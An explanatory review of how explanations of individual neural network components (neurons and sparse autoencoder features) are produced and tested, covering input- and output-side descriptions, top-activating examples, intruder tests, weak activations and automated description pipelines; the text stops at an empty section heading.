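# How explanations of individual neural network components are tested, and whether the tests agree

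## Components, activations and the two questions an explanation answers

A neural network computes its output using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs well. Nobody chooses the individual weights, so nobody knows in advance what a given part of the trained network does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's inner workings. They often take one small part at a time and give it a short explanation, for instance that it responds to plants, or to the first word in a sentence. A component is a part that researchers explain on its own in this way. Most of the research concerns neurons and the features of sparse autoencoders. The earliest work was on image models, but most of it is now on language models.

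An explanation of a component can be wrong, and researchers have several ways to test it. The tests measure different things, so an explanation that passes one may fail another.

### What a neuron does

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, represents its internal state at each token as a vector (a long list of numbers). The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

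Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which treats each position separately. The MLP consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state and puts the sum through a simple function. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the product back to the state. With $h$ for the internal state, $k_i$ for the weights through which neuron $i$ reads it, and $v_i$ for the fixed vector that the neuron writes:

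$$a_i = f(k_i \cdot h), \qquad \text{MLP}(h) = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) describes it this way, apart from small constants. The earlier *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that $k_i$ acts as a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and $v_i$ as a stored value that represents the tokens likely to follow. The version of GPT-2 studied in the 2022 paper has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, which makes nearly 37,000 such pairs.

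*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the example of a toy neuron with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The weighted sum is 0.666. The function $f$ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the activation is also 0.666. Another neuron in the example has only negative weights. Its weighted sum is about −3, so its activation is zero.

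Many recent models use gated neurons, which have two sets of reading weights and multiply their results: $a_i = (g_i \cdot h)\,\text{Swish}(k_i \cdot h)$, where Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) analyses these neurons in the same way as the older ones. Unlike the older neurons, a gated neuron can have a large negative activation, in which case it subtracts its vector from the state instead of adding it. Some researchers therefore explain a neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

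### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

Neurons are the obvious components to explain, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular combination of many neurons. The directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once. Any single neuron would then take part in many concepts, so the inputs that activate it would seem unrelated.

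If that is right, the thing to explain is the direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It receives the model's internal state and has to rebuild it from a long list of candidate directions, with only a few active at a time:

$$z_i = \sigma(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad h \approx \sum_i z_i d_i + b$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $\sigma$ is a function that keeps most activations at zero, and $b_i$ and $b$ are constants. An SAE feature is one of these directions together with its activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) treats a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector $e_i$ that reads from the state and a decoder vector $d_i$ that writes into it. This makes a feature look much like a neuron, and most tests apply to both.

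An MLP's neurons add up exactly to its output because they make up the MLP, while SAE features add up only to an approximation of it. In the middle layers that Ye and colleagues report, the SAE accounted for about 70% of the variance in the MLP's output in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and about 59% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Even a perfect explanation of every feature would leave the rest of the variance unexplained.

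Attention heads fit this scheme less well. Each layer's attention part contains several heads that run side by side. A head computes how much weight each token should give to other tokens, then adds a weighted mix of information from them. Its output depends on pairs of positions and is a vector whose direction changes with the text, so there is no single number per token by which to rank texts. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any part whose activation is one number as a unit, which excludes attention heads. One attempt to break heads down further, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), used GPT-2 and needed separate learned features for what a token searches for, what makes it a match, and the information it passes on.

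### The input side and the output side

Because a component both reads and writes, "what does it do?" is really two questions. An input-side explanation describes which texts make the component active. It approximates a function from a text $s$ to an activation:

$$s \mapsto a_i(s)$$

An output-side explanation describes how the component's activity changes what the model produces. It approximates a function from an activation $\alpha$ to the model's predictions:

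$$\alpha \mapsto P(\text{next token} \mid s,\ \text{do}(a_i = \alpha))$$

The "do" means that a researcher overrides the activation and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The output-side function also takes the text $s$ as an input, because the same change to the activation can have different effects in different contexts. In an image generator that Feucht and Bau describe, activating the "door" neurons added extra doors to buildings but not to the sky.

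A transformer's design doesn't require a component's reading weights and the vector it writes to concern the same concept. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. "Business competition" is a fair description of what activates the feature, and "war" is a fair description of its effect on the output, but a reader couldn't guess either from the other. The two descriptions make sense together because the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

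This is common. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, illustrate it with a feature that fires on words about cats and promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Among the SAE features for which they obtained reliable descriptions of both input and output, 70.7% had input and output meanings that were not equivalent. The share must depend partly on how strictly one defines "equivalent", but it is hard to think of a definition that would make it small.

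Whether a component seems polysemantic can depend on whether one looks at its inputs or its outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B that is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for a question about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron's output promotes "John", for the tool John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The existing automated description, written from the texts that activate the neuron, does not mention John.

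Sometimes only the input side or only the output side of a component can be interpreted. Liu and Deng measured, from the weights, what share of SAE features match a coherent group of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that matched output tokens was near zero in the early layers and rose above 50% in the last layer. The share that matched input tokens started very high and was negligible after the first third of the model.

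### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers draw on recorded activations, written descriptions and interventions. They record activations by running the model over a large body of text and storing the component's activation on every token. They then usually look for what the top-activating examples, the passages where the activation is highest, have in common. These examples are evidence only about what activates the component, and they depend on the text used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that different datasets can lead to inconsistent descriptions, and that a feature can look "dead" because nothing in the dataset activates it.

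A model has too many components for people to describe by hand, so a language model, called the explainer, usually writes the descriptions from top-activating examples or other evidence. A scorer, which may be another model or a person, then uses each description to predict how the component will behave. The description is a claim about the component, and the scorer's success or failure is the evidence for or against it.

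Researchers intervene by changing something and measuring the result. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average. Zeroing an SAE feature amounts to subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the internal state. In one image classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, ablating a single "snow" neuron cut accuracy on the class "ski resort" by 9–10%. In steering, researchers force an activation up or down while the model writes, often from a bland opening such as "I think", and read the output. Researchers can also intervene on the input. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work that removes a word from a phrase and measures how much a neuron's activation changes, which gives causal evidence about how the input affects the neuron.

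Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, is a cheaper way to get at the output side. It multiplies the component's output vector by the matrix $W_U$ with which the model turns its final state into token scores:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_i)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies before this matrix. The projection has one entry per token, and the highest entries show which tokens the component promotes. For one neuron in GPT-2, "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda" are near the top. The method doesn't require running the model on any text, but it skips every layer between the component and the output, and those layers may alter or cancel the effect. A projection is therefore a prediction about what steering or ablation would show.

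### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the component does, and plausible if it sounds right to a reader. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a medical model whose decision seems to rest on a neuron for lung opacity, when the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings. A doctor would find the label convincing and miss the model's reliance on those markings, which the doctor needs to know about.

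People and methods also find meaning where there is none. When Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for concepts in the top tokens of GPT-2's output vectors, the students matched 37% of the tokens to a concept, but they also matched 16% of the tokens from random vectors. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several standard methods, including sparse autoencoders, can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. So a sensible-sounding description is weak evidence by itself. Its faithfulness also depends on what it is meant to explain. "Business competition" is faithful to when the trade-war feature fires but explains almost nothing about the feature's effect.

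### From labelled image neurons to language models

The systematic labelling of neurons goes back to Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. They compared the image regions where a neuron was most active with regions labelled with concepts such as "head", and gave the neuron the label that overlapped best. In 2023 a team at OpenAI applied the idea to text by having GPT-4 describe GPT-2's neurons, with poor results for most of them. The standard explanation was polysemanticity, and that year much of the field turned to SAE features. Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, later issued as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), supported the move. In random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features, the neurons were significantly less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts. Later work questioned the size of this advantage. Ye and colleagues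 found that neurons and SAE features scored in a similar range, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. In October and November 2026, Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project, argued that neurons are largely understandable after all in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, written with Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026). Shone and Dunlap argued the same. The matter is not settled, and a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that the number of neurons a model needs per token rises with its size, from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family.

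### What people use the explanations for

Researchers increasingly use these explanations for practical purposes. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into components towards monitoring models and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Such work can still use components. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap pick neurons by their top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and a readout of the tokens they promote. They use these neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and help an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model.

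To detect harmful text with a neuron, the input-side description has to be right, because the neuron must fire on that text. Steering depends on the output side, so someone who amplified the trade-war feature to get more business writing would get writing about war instead. An auditor may need both descriptions, since a search for "John" in automated descriptions would miss the neuron that adds "John" to the output.

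## What a component's recorded activations show

Neuronpedia, a public website about individual features, uses about 2.1 million tokens to record activations for one set of features in the language model Qwen3-4B. The text consists of 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. The feature set has 163,840 features for a single layer. A complete record would contain about 340 billion activations, almost all of them zero, so researchers keep only a small selection for each feature.

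Researchers most often keep the top-activating examples. They rank passages by a single number, such as the highest activation on any token. In image models, a component often outputs a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture, and researchers may rank images by the grid's average. They can instead sample from the whole range of activations. If they divide the range into deciles, each group contains the same number of examples, and the top decile may run from fairly weak activations up to the maximum. If they use bands of equal width between zero and the maximum, the upper bands contain far fewer examples. A claim that a component is easy to interpret "at high activations" may therefore cover a tenth of its activations or only a handful. Cammarata thinks percentiles are more common because they are easier to think about.

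The last step is to look for what the examples have in common, and some people find patterns more readily than others. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Some sets were a neuron's top examples and others were random, and the annotators didn't know which. A pattern could be a topic, word or structure shared by at least three of the ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets, so the top examples had more in common than random sentences did. But one annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, while another found 1.6.

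### Spotting the example that does not belong

Researchers can test whether examples share a pattern without anyone describing it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did so by adapting a test that Chang and colleagues introduced in 2009 for topic models. A judge sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four of them activate the feature, at strengths from the same decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the tokens on which the feature fires, and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder so that the highlighting doesn't reveal the answer. The judge tries to identify the intruder, and would be right 20% of the time by guessing. The feature's score is the judge's accuracy, averaged over deciles.

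Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters, and took the test themselves on 56 features. They were right 65% of the time, and 78% of the time on the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Scores from Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from 2024, put the features in much the same order as the human scores did (a rank correlation of 0.85) but were generally lower. The sample is small, with 10 to 20 human trials per feature, and the people taking the test had also designed it. Still, the result supports their view that a feature can be interpretable even if no short phrase captures its meaning.

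The test also shows how a feature's meaning changes with the strength of its activation. Accuracy was up to 20 percentage points lower in the weakest decile of activations than in the strongest, but well above chance. For the most interpretable features, it stayed above 75% in every decile. Paulo and Belrose then made the task harder by using five passages that all activate the feature, with the intruder differing only in its decile. If a feature were either on or off and had a single meaning, the judge could only guess, and would be right 20% of the time. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, found a very weak example among very strong ones 51% of the time, but a strong example among weak ones only about 13% of the time. One possible reason for the low score is that the strong example is the clearest case of the pattern, so the judge picks a vaguer one as the intruder. Both results differ from chance,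 so most of these features can't be both binary and limited to a single meaning.

A cheaper variant does without a large model. It converts passages into vectors with a small embedding model, which places texts of similar meaning near one another, and checks whether a new activating passage lies closer to other activating passages than to non-activating ones. For a new passage with vector $q$, and $N$ passages of each kind with vectors $e^+$ and $e^-$, the measure is

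$$\Delta(q) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e^+} \cos(q, e^+) - \sum_{e^-} \cos(q, e^-)\right)$$

The embedding score should be high for activating passages and low for the others, but it separated them little better than chance, except in the top decile. It also agreed only moderately with the human scores (a correlation of 0.48). Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model captures the passage as a whole and misses the token on which the feature fires.

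A high score on the odd-one-out test shows that a feature's examples are recognisably alike, but it doesn't show how narrowly the feature responds. The intruders are passages that activate some other feature, so most of them are probably about a different topic, and a judge can often pick them out by that alone. A feature for interest rates and a feature for anything to do with money might both score well. All five passages also come from the same body of text, so a feature could score well because of a pattern that doesn't hold in other texts.

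### The same component on different texts

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can follow a different pattern in each dataset. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with the date of an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear interpretation and had no reason to doubt it. Across four datasets, the annotated neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

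The researchers also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons and are not expected to have a meaning. Annotators found patterns in 82% of their top-activating sets, about as often as for the neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so those furthest out in any given direction tend to be alike. The datasets also occupy separate regions, so a different group of similar sentences activates the direction most strongly in each dataset. A few unusual sentences account for many of the top activations. In the Quora data, the most outlying 1% of sentences made up 48% of them, although the patterns still varied between datasets after the researchers removed those sentences.

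Some directions did keep a meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single dataset, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four datasets at once, but the tokens involved were mostly very common words such as "can", "is" and "that".

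Not all of these results apply to the neurons that researchers study today. Bolukbasi and colleagues used "neuron" for one of the 768 numbers in BERT's final state at a marker token that opens each sentence. An MLP neuron applies its own nonlinear function to its input, so it is a better candidate for a natural unit than one of those numbers or a random direction. The finding about random directions has a more recent parallel. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that common measures of SAE quality often fail to distinguish features of a trained model from features of a model with random weights. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore poor evidence that training produced it.

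Dependence on the dataset is harder to dismiss, because any component's top examples come from some body of text. An obvious remedy is to use a mixed dataset. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its examples from the Pile and studied neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than other neurons. Each neuron's top examples came from at least two of the Pile's sub-collections, which makes a shared pattern more convincing, although by the paper's own account a neuron might still reach its highest activations in only one kind of text. Even a broad mixture also contains little of what a model meets in unusual use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the recent claims that neurons are interpretable, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the results depend on which texts the researchers used, and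 proposes trying gibberish, patterns that the model must learn within the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The proposal seems right for anyone who wants to use interpretability to find unexpected behaviour, since the texts that provoke it are likely to be missing from a standard collection.

### What the top examples leave out

Some components never fire in the sampled text. A feature that fires on one token in ten million has about an 80% chance of never firing in a sample of 2.1 million tokens, which would make it look dead. A feature that fires once per million tokens would probably fire in that sample, but only about twice, and two examples can share a pattern by chance. Collecting more text helps with rare features, but it can't prove that a feature never fires.

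A ranking by highest activation also leaves out the large negative activations of gated neurons. The Swish factor in such a neuron's activation, $(g_i \cdot h)\,\text{Swish}(k_i \cdot h)$, is close to zero unless $k_i \cdot h$ is positive, in which case researchers say that the gate is open. When $k_i \cdot h$ is large, Swish changes it very little, so the activation is roughly a plain product:

$$a_i \approx (g_i \cdot h)(k_i \cdot h) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\big((k_i + g_i)\cdot h\big)^2 - \big((k_i - g_i)\cdot h\big)^2\right]$$

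The activation is strongly positive when the state lines up with $k_i + g_i$, and strongly negative when it lines up with $k_i - g_i$. These are different directions, so the texts that produce them may have nothing in common. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore splits every neuron by sign and treats the sum and the difference as two separate reading vectors. The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found to promote "John" opens its gate only for negative activations, so someone who looked only at its highest positive activations would never see its gate open. Counting the signs separately also changes the totals. Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of the units in Qwen3-32B have one main job treats each sign as a unit, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs on opposite signs counts as two units with one main job each.

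Finally, the top examples leave out everything between the highest activations and zero. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, give a clear case from ResNet-50, an image classifier. The strongest activations of neuron 136 come from pictures of snow and skiing, while its lower activations come largely from dogs and similar animals. Another neuron, number 140, responds to birds throughout, but to different kinds at different strengths. Cammarata reports that weak activations in language models usually bring in related things, as with a bird neuron, and seldom unrelated ones. A neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly on MAGA hats and on his associates, and a neuron for the Titanic fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. He adds that the share of neurons with one job depends a good deal on how far down the range one looks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs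 and Transcoders* is less favourable to neurons. It found them polysemantic over broad ranges of activation, although their top activations could be as consistent as those of transcoder features. (A transcoder is similar to an SAE but learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input.)

If a neuron responds to snow strongly and to dogs weakly, a single label will be incomplete whichever part of the range it comes from. Oikarinen and Weng therefore explain a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. Their method estimates how likely each concept $c$ is to be present in each image $x$, either from human labels or with SigLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text fits an image. It then looks for a few weights $w_c$ that make the sum match the neuron's activations over the whole range:

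$$a(x) \approx \sum_c w_c\, P(c \mid x)$$

A regression that penalizes the number of concepts narrows down the candidates. A search then adds concepts one at a time, up to ten, and stops when another would hardly improve the fit. For neuron 136, the result begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. Earlier work had divided a neuron's activation range into five parts and given each its own logical formula, but Oikarinen and Weng found the resulting explanations, with 15 concepts per neuron, hard to understand.

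On new images, the SigLIP version's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. A correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variance. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's output. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average, their method scored 0.07 and the earlier ones about 0.02, so most of what these neurons do across their whole range of activations remains unexplained.

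### How much the weak activations matter

This would be a minor problem if a component affected the output only when it fired strongly. Whether that is so is in dispute. Oikarinen and Weng tested it by setting each of ResNet-50's neurons to zero, one at a time, and measuring what happened on the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each image $x$ they computed the impact $I_k(x)$ of neuron $k$, which combines the change in accuracy and the change in loss (the penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability). They then worked out what fraction of the neuron's total impact came from the images that activated it most:

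$$TI_k(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top } \beta} |I_k(x)|}{\sum_{\text{all } x} |I_k(x)|}$$

The table gives the averages for the first layer, the last group of layers and the whole network.

| Most activating images | First layer | Last group of layers | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
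| 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Two well-known methods for labelling image neurons use the 15 and the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly, which account for 0.3% and 1.5% of the average neuron's impact. An image in the top 0.2% has nearly eight times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of these images that their total impact is small. Impact is also calculated by adding up absolute values, so if removing a neuron makes the network slightly better on some images and slightly worse on others, these changes count in full even though they cancel out on average. Some of the impact at low activations may come from such changes.

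By contrast, Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, conclude from a study of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and, on the negative side, below the 3rd. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model has many small MLPs, called experts. A router picks a few experts to run for each token, and one shared expert always runs. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. They left the shared expert unchanged. The model's loss, which is higher when it gives the actual next token a lower probability, rose by 2.9%.

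*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* supports the idea that weak activations contribute to an MLP's output but have little effect on the model's predictions. When only the strongest neurons were kept (about 50 works well, according to the paper), the MLP's output was further from the original than a transcoder's was, but the model's predictions were closer to the original ones than they were with the transcoder.

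The strongest 8% of neurons change from token to token, so a model that keeps only those on each token still uses more than 8% of its neurons across a text. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons of six mixture-of-experts models by their importance for a given kind of text, such as code, and permanently removed the top 10%. After the top neurons for code were removed, none of the models solved more than 0.4% of the problems in two programming tests. Removing the same number of low-ranked neurons lowered scores by at most five percentage points.

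### Does the result hold for other models?

Goodfire's figure comes from one model, and inneratom-ai checked whether others behave the same way. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, measuring how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have ordinary MLPs without experts.

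| Dense model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed to account for a single prediction at this level of accuracy falls with model size in every family. In Gemma 3 it falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grows 36-fold, so the number needed still rises steeply. The falling share fits the view that larger models use their neurons more selectively. The rising count matters to anyone trying to explain a prediction, because a larger model gives them more neurons to read. Neither trend shows whether the individual neurons are easy to understand.

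The same study recalculated the figure for Goodfire's own model and found that, with the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. That implies the rule keeps roughly 500 neurons per layer in the shared expert, which is all of them, in addition to the 320. If the shared expert's neurons compete with the rest, the share falls to 12%, so most of the increase to 18% comes from keeping every neuron in the shared expert, including the weak ones. The corrected share is still lower than the largest Gemma 3 model's.

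Goodfire's choice of a mixture-of-experts model may also have helped. *The Expert Strikes Back* found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in dense models, and the gap widens when the router selects fewer experts. This may be partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The study didn't repeat this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is. But Cammarata reports that dense and mixture-of-experts models look about equally clean.

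### Why all these results can be true

Oikarinen and Weng measured how a single neuron's effect is distributed across its range of activations. The two language model studies measured how much the loss rises when thousands of weak activations are removed at once. These quantities can differ greatly. Suppose that 10,000 weak activations each shift a token's score by a small amount $\varepsilon$, randomly up or down. The absolute values of their individual effects add up to $10{,}000\,\varepsilon$. Removing them all at once typically shifts the score by only $\sqrt{10{,}000}\,\varepsilon = 100\,\varepsilon$, because their effects mostly cancel. Weak activations could therefore account for most of every neuron's effect even if removing them all together barely affected the model. Real activations aren't independent, so the cancellation may be much weaker, and later layers may dampen or amplify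 the remaining shift.

The studies also rank different things. Oikarinen and Weng ranked the images for a given neuron, while Goodfire ranked the neurons on a given token. An activation can be high for its neuron and still fall outside the top 320 if many other neurons in the layer fire more strongly. Goodfire's statement about the 97th percentile concerns a neuron's own range, so it is the closest counterpart to the ResNet-50 result. But Goodfire supports it by removing weak activations, not by adding up a neuron's effects input by input. The networks themselves may also differ, since one classifies images and the other predicts text.

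A direct comparison would need both measurements in the same language model, on the same texts and with the same measure of change in the output. For a sample of neurons, researchers would divide the positive and the negative activations into percentile ranges. They would then remove the activations in one range $B$, first for one neuron at a time and then for all of the sampled neurons together, and compare the results:

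$$R(B) = \frac{\text{effect of removing range } B \text{ from all neurons together}}{\text{sum of the effects of removing it from each neuron alone}}$$

If $R$ were far below 1 for the weak ranges, the weak activations would mostly cancel out, and explanations based on strong activations would miss little that matters to the output. If $R$ were close to 1, the weak activations would push in consistent directions, and top-activating examples would leave out a real part of what each neuron does. Swapping each weak activation for one that the same neuron produced on another token would also help. This keeps the usual amount of weak activity but destroys any information in it, so a rise in loss would show that the model uses that information. The researchers would need to report results separately for each kind of text, because a weak activation that is essential in one sentence out of ten thousand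 would barely change the average loss.

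## How automated methods write descriptions

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) reports that the best human annotator needed about 3.6 minutes to describe one neuron from its top-activating examples. At that pace, describing all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would take about 27,500 hours. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) automated the work by having GPT-4 describe the roughly 300,000 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL. The descriptions predicted the neurons' activations poorly, with an average correlation of 0.15, but most later pipelines keep the same basic design. A researcher picks passages on which the component is active, marks the active tokens and adds instructions, and a language model returns a short phrase.

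### Examples, marks and instructions

Most pipelines write descriptions from top-activating examples, the passages that activate a component most strongly. Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, drew these passages from a million chatbot conversations and ten billion tokens of web text, with separate sets for each neuron's positive and negative activations, and gave the explainer 10 to 20 at a time. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, compared several ways of choosing examples for SAE features of GPT-2. Top examples produced narrow descriptions, while passages sampled from the whole range of activations produced descriptions that scored higher and did better on weak activations. However, the test passages also came from the whole range, which favours descriptions written from the same mixture.

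Bills and colleagues showed the explainer a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. This format breaks up the text and makes it hard to read. EleutherAI and Transluce print the passage normally and put brackets around the strongly activating tokens. Choi and colleagues compared the two formats and got better descriptions with brackets, even though brackets don't show how strongly each marked token activates the neuron.

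The explainer's instructions also affect its descriptions. Neuronpedia has used a prompt that requires a specific pattern in 3 to 20 words, without openings such as "words related to". In one case, the evidence included word fragments such as "Cym", "Gael" and "wydd". The explainer's output described a list of fragments as "less of a semantic explanation" and gave "Celtic languages and culture" instead. If the feature responds only to those fragments, that description is too broad. Telling the explainer to reason step by step doesn't seem to help. EleutherAI got vaguer descriptions that way, and Choi and colleagues got lower scores.

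McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, points out that many distinct features share the same short description, so a reader can't use it to tell them apart. *Semantic Regexes* replaces free text with a small formal language that has building blocks for words and meanings, plus modifiers for context. Its descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent.

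### Choosing among several candidates

An explainer writes different descriptions of the same neuron on different attempts, and some are much better than others. For one neuron, Transluce's explainer proposed "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" on one attempt and the word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" on another. The first description scored 0.01 and the second scored 0.86.

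To get these scores, a scorer reads a candidate description and predicts the neuron's activation on every token of 25 new passages. Twenty are top-activating passages and five are random, so a description that would fit almost any text loses points. With $E_1, \dots, E_k$ for the candidates and $\hat a_i(\cdot \mid E_j)$ for the activations predicted from candidate $j$, the pipeline keeps the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the true activations:

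$$E^* = \arg\max_{E_j}\ \text{corr}\big(\hat a_i(\cdot \mid E_j),\ a_i(\cdot)\big)$$

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write better descriptions. They generated 50 candidates each for the positive and negative activations of 2,000 neurons, and trained the model on the best ones. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 candidates per sign for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The whole database cost about \$21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

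For comparison, one of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand. This researcher had consistently outscored three other experts in a trial, saw the same examples as the explainer, and could check a description's score and revise it. On new passages, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55, and the automated description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

The scorer may have favoured the automated descriptions, since Choi and colleagues had trained it on descriptions by a similar explainer. With a larger Llama model that was prompted to score descriptions but not trained for it, the averages were 0.38 and 0.34, and the automated descriptions scored higher for 65 neurons. The pipeline also made 25 attempts at each neuron, while the annotator made about three. The comparison is good evidence that the pipeline can match a skilled person at predicting strong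 activations, but weaker evidence that the descriptions are right, because nearly all of the test passages were top-activating. People who used the database found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no connection to the Bible.

### A feature that fires on "stop"

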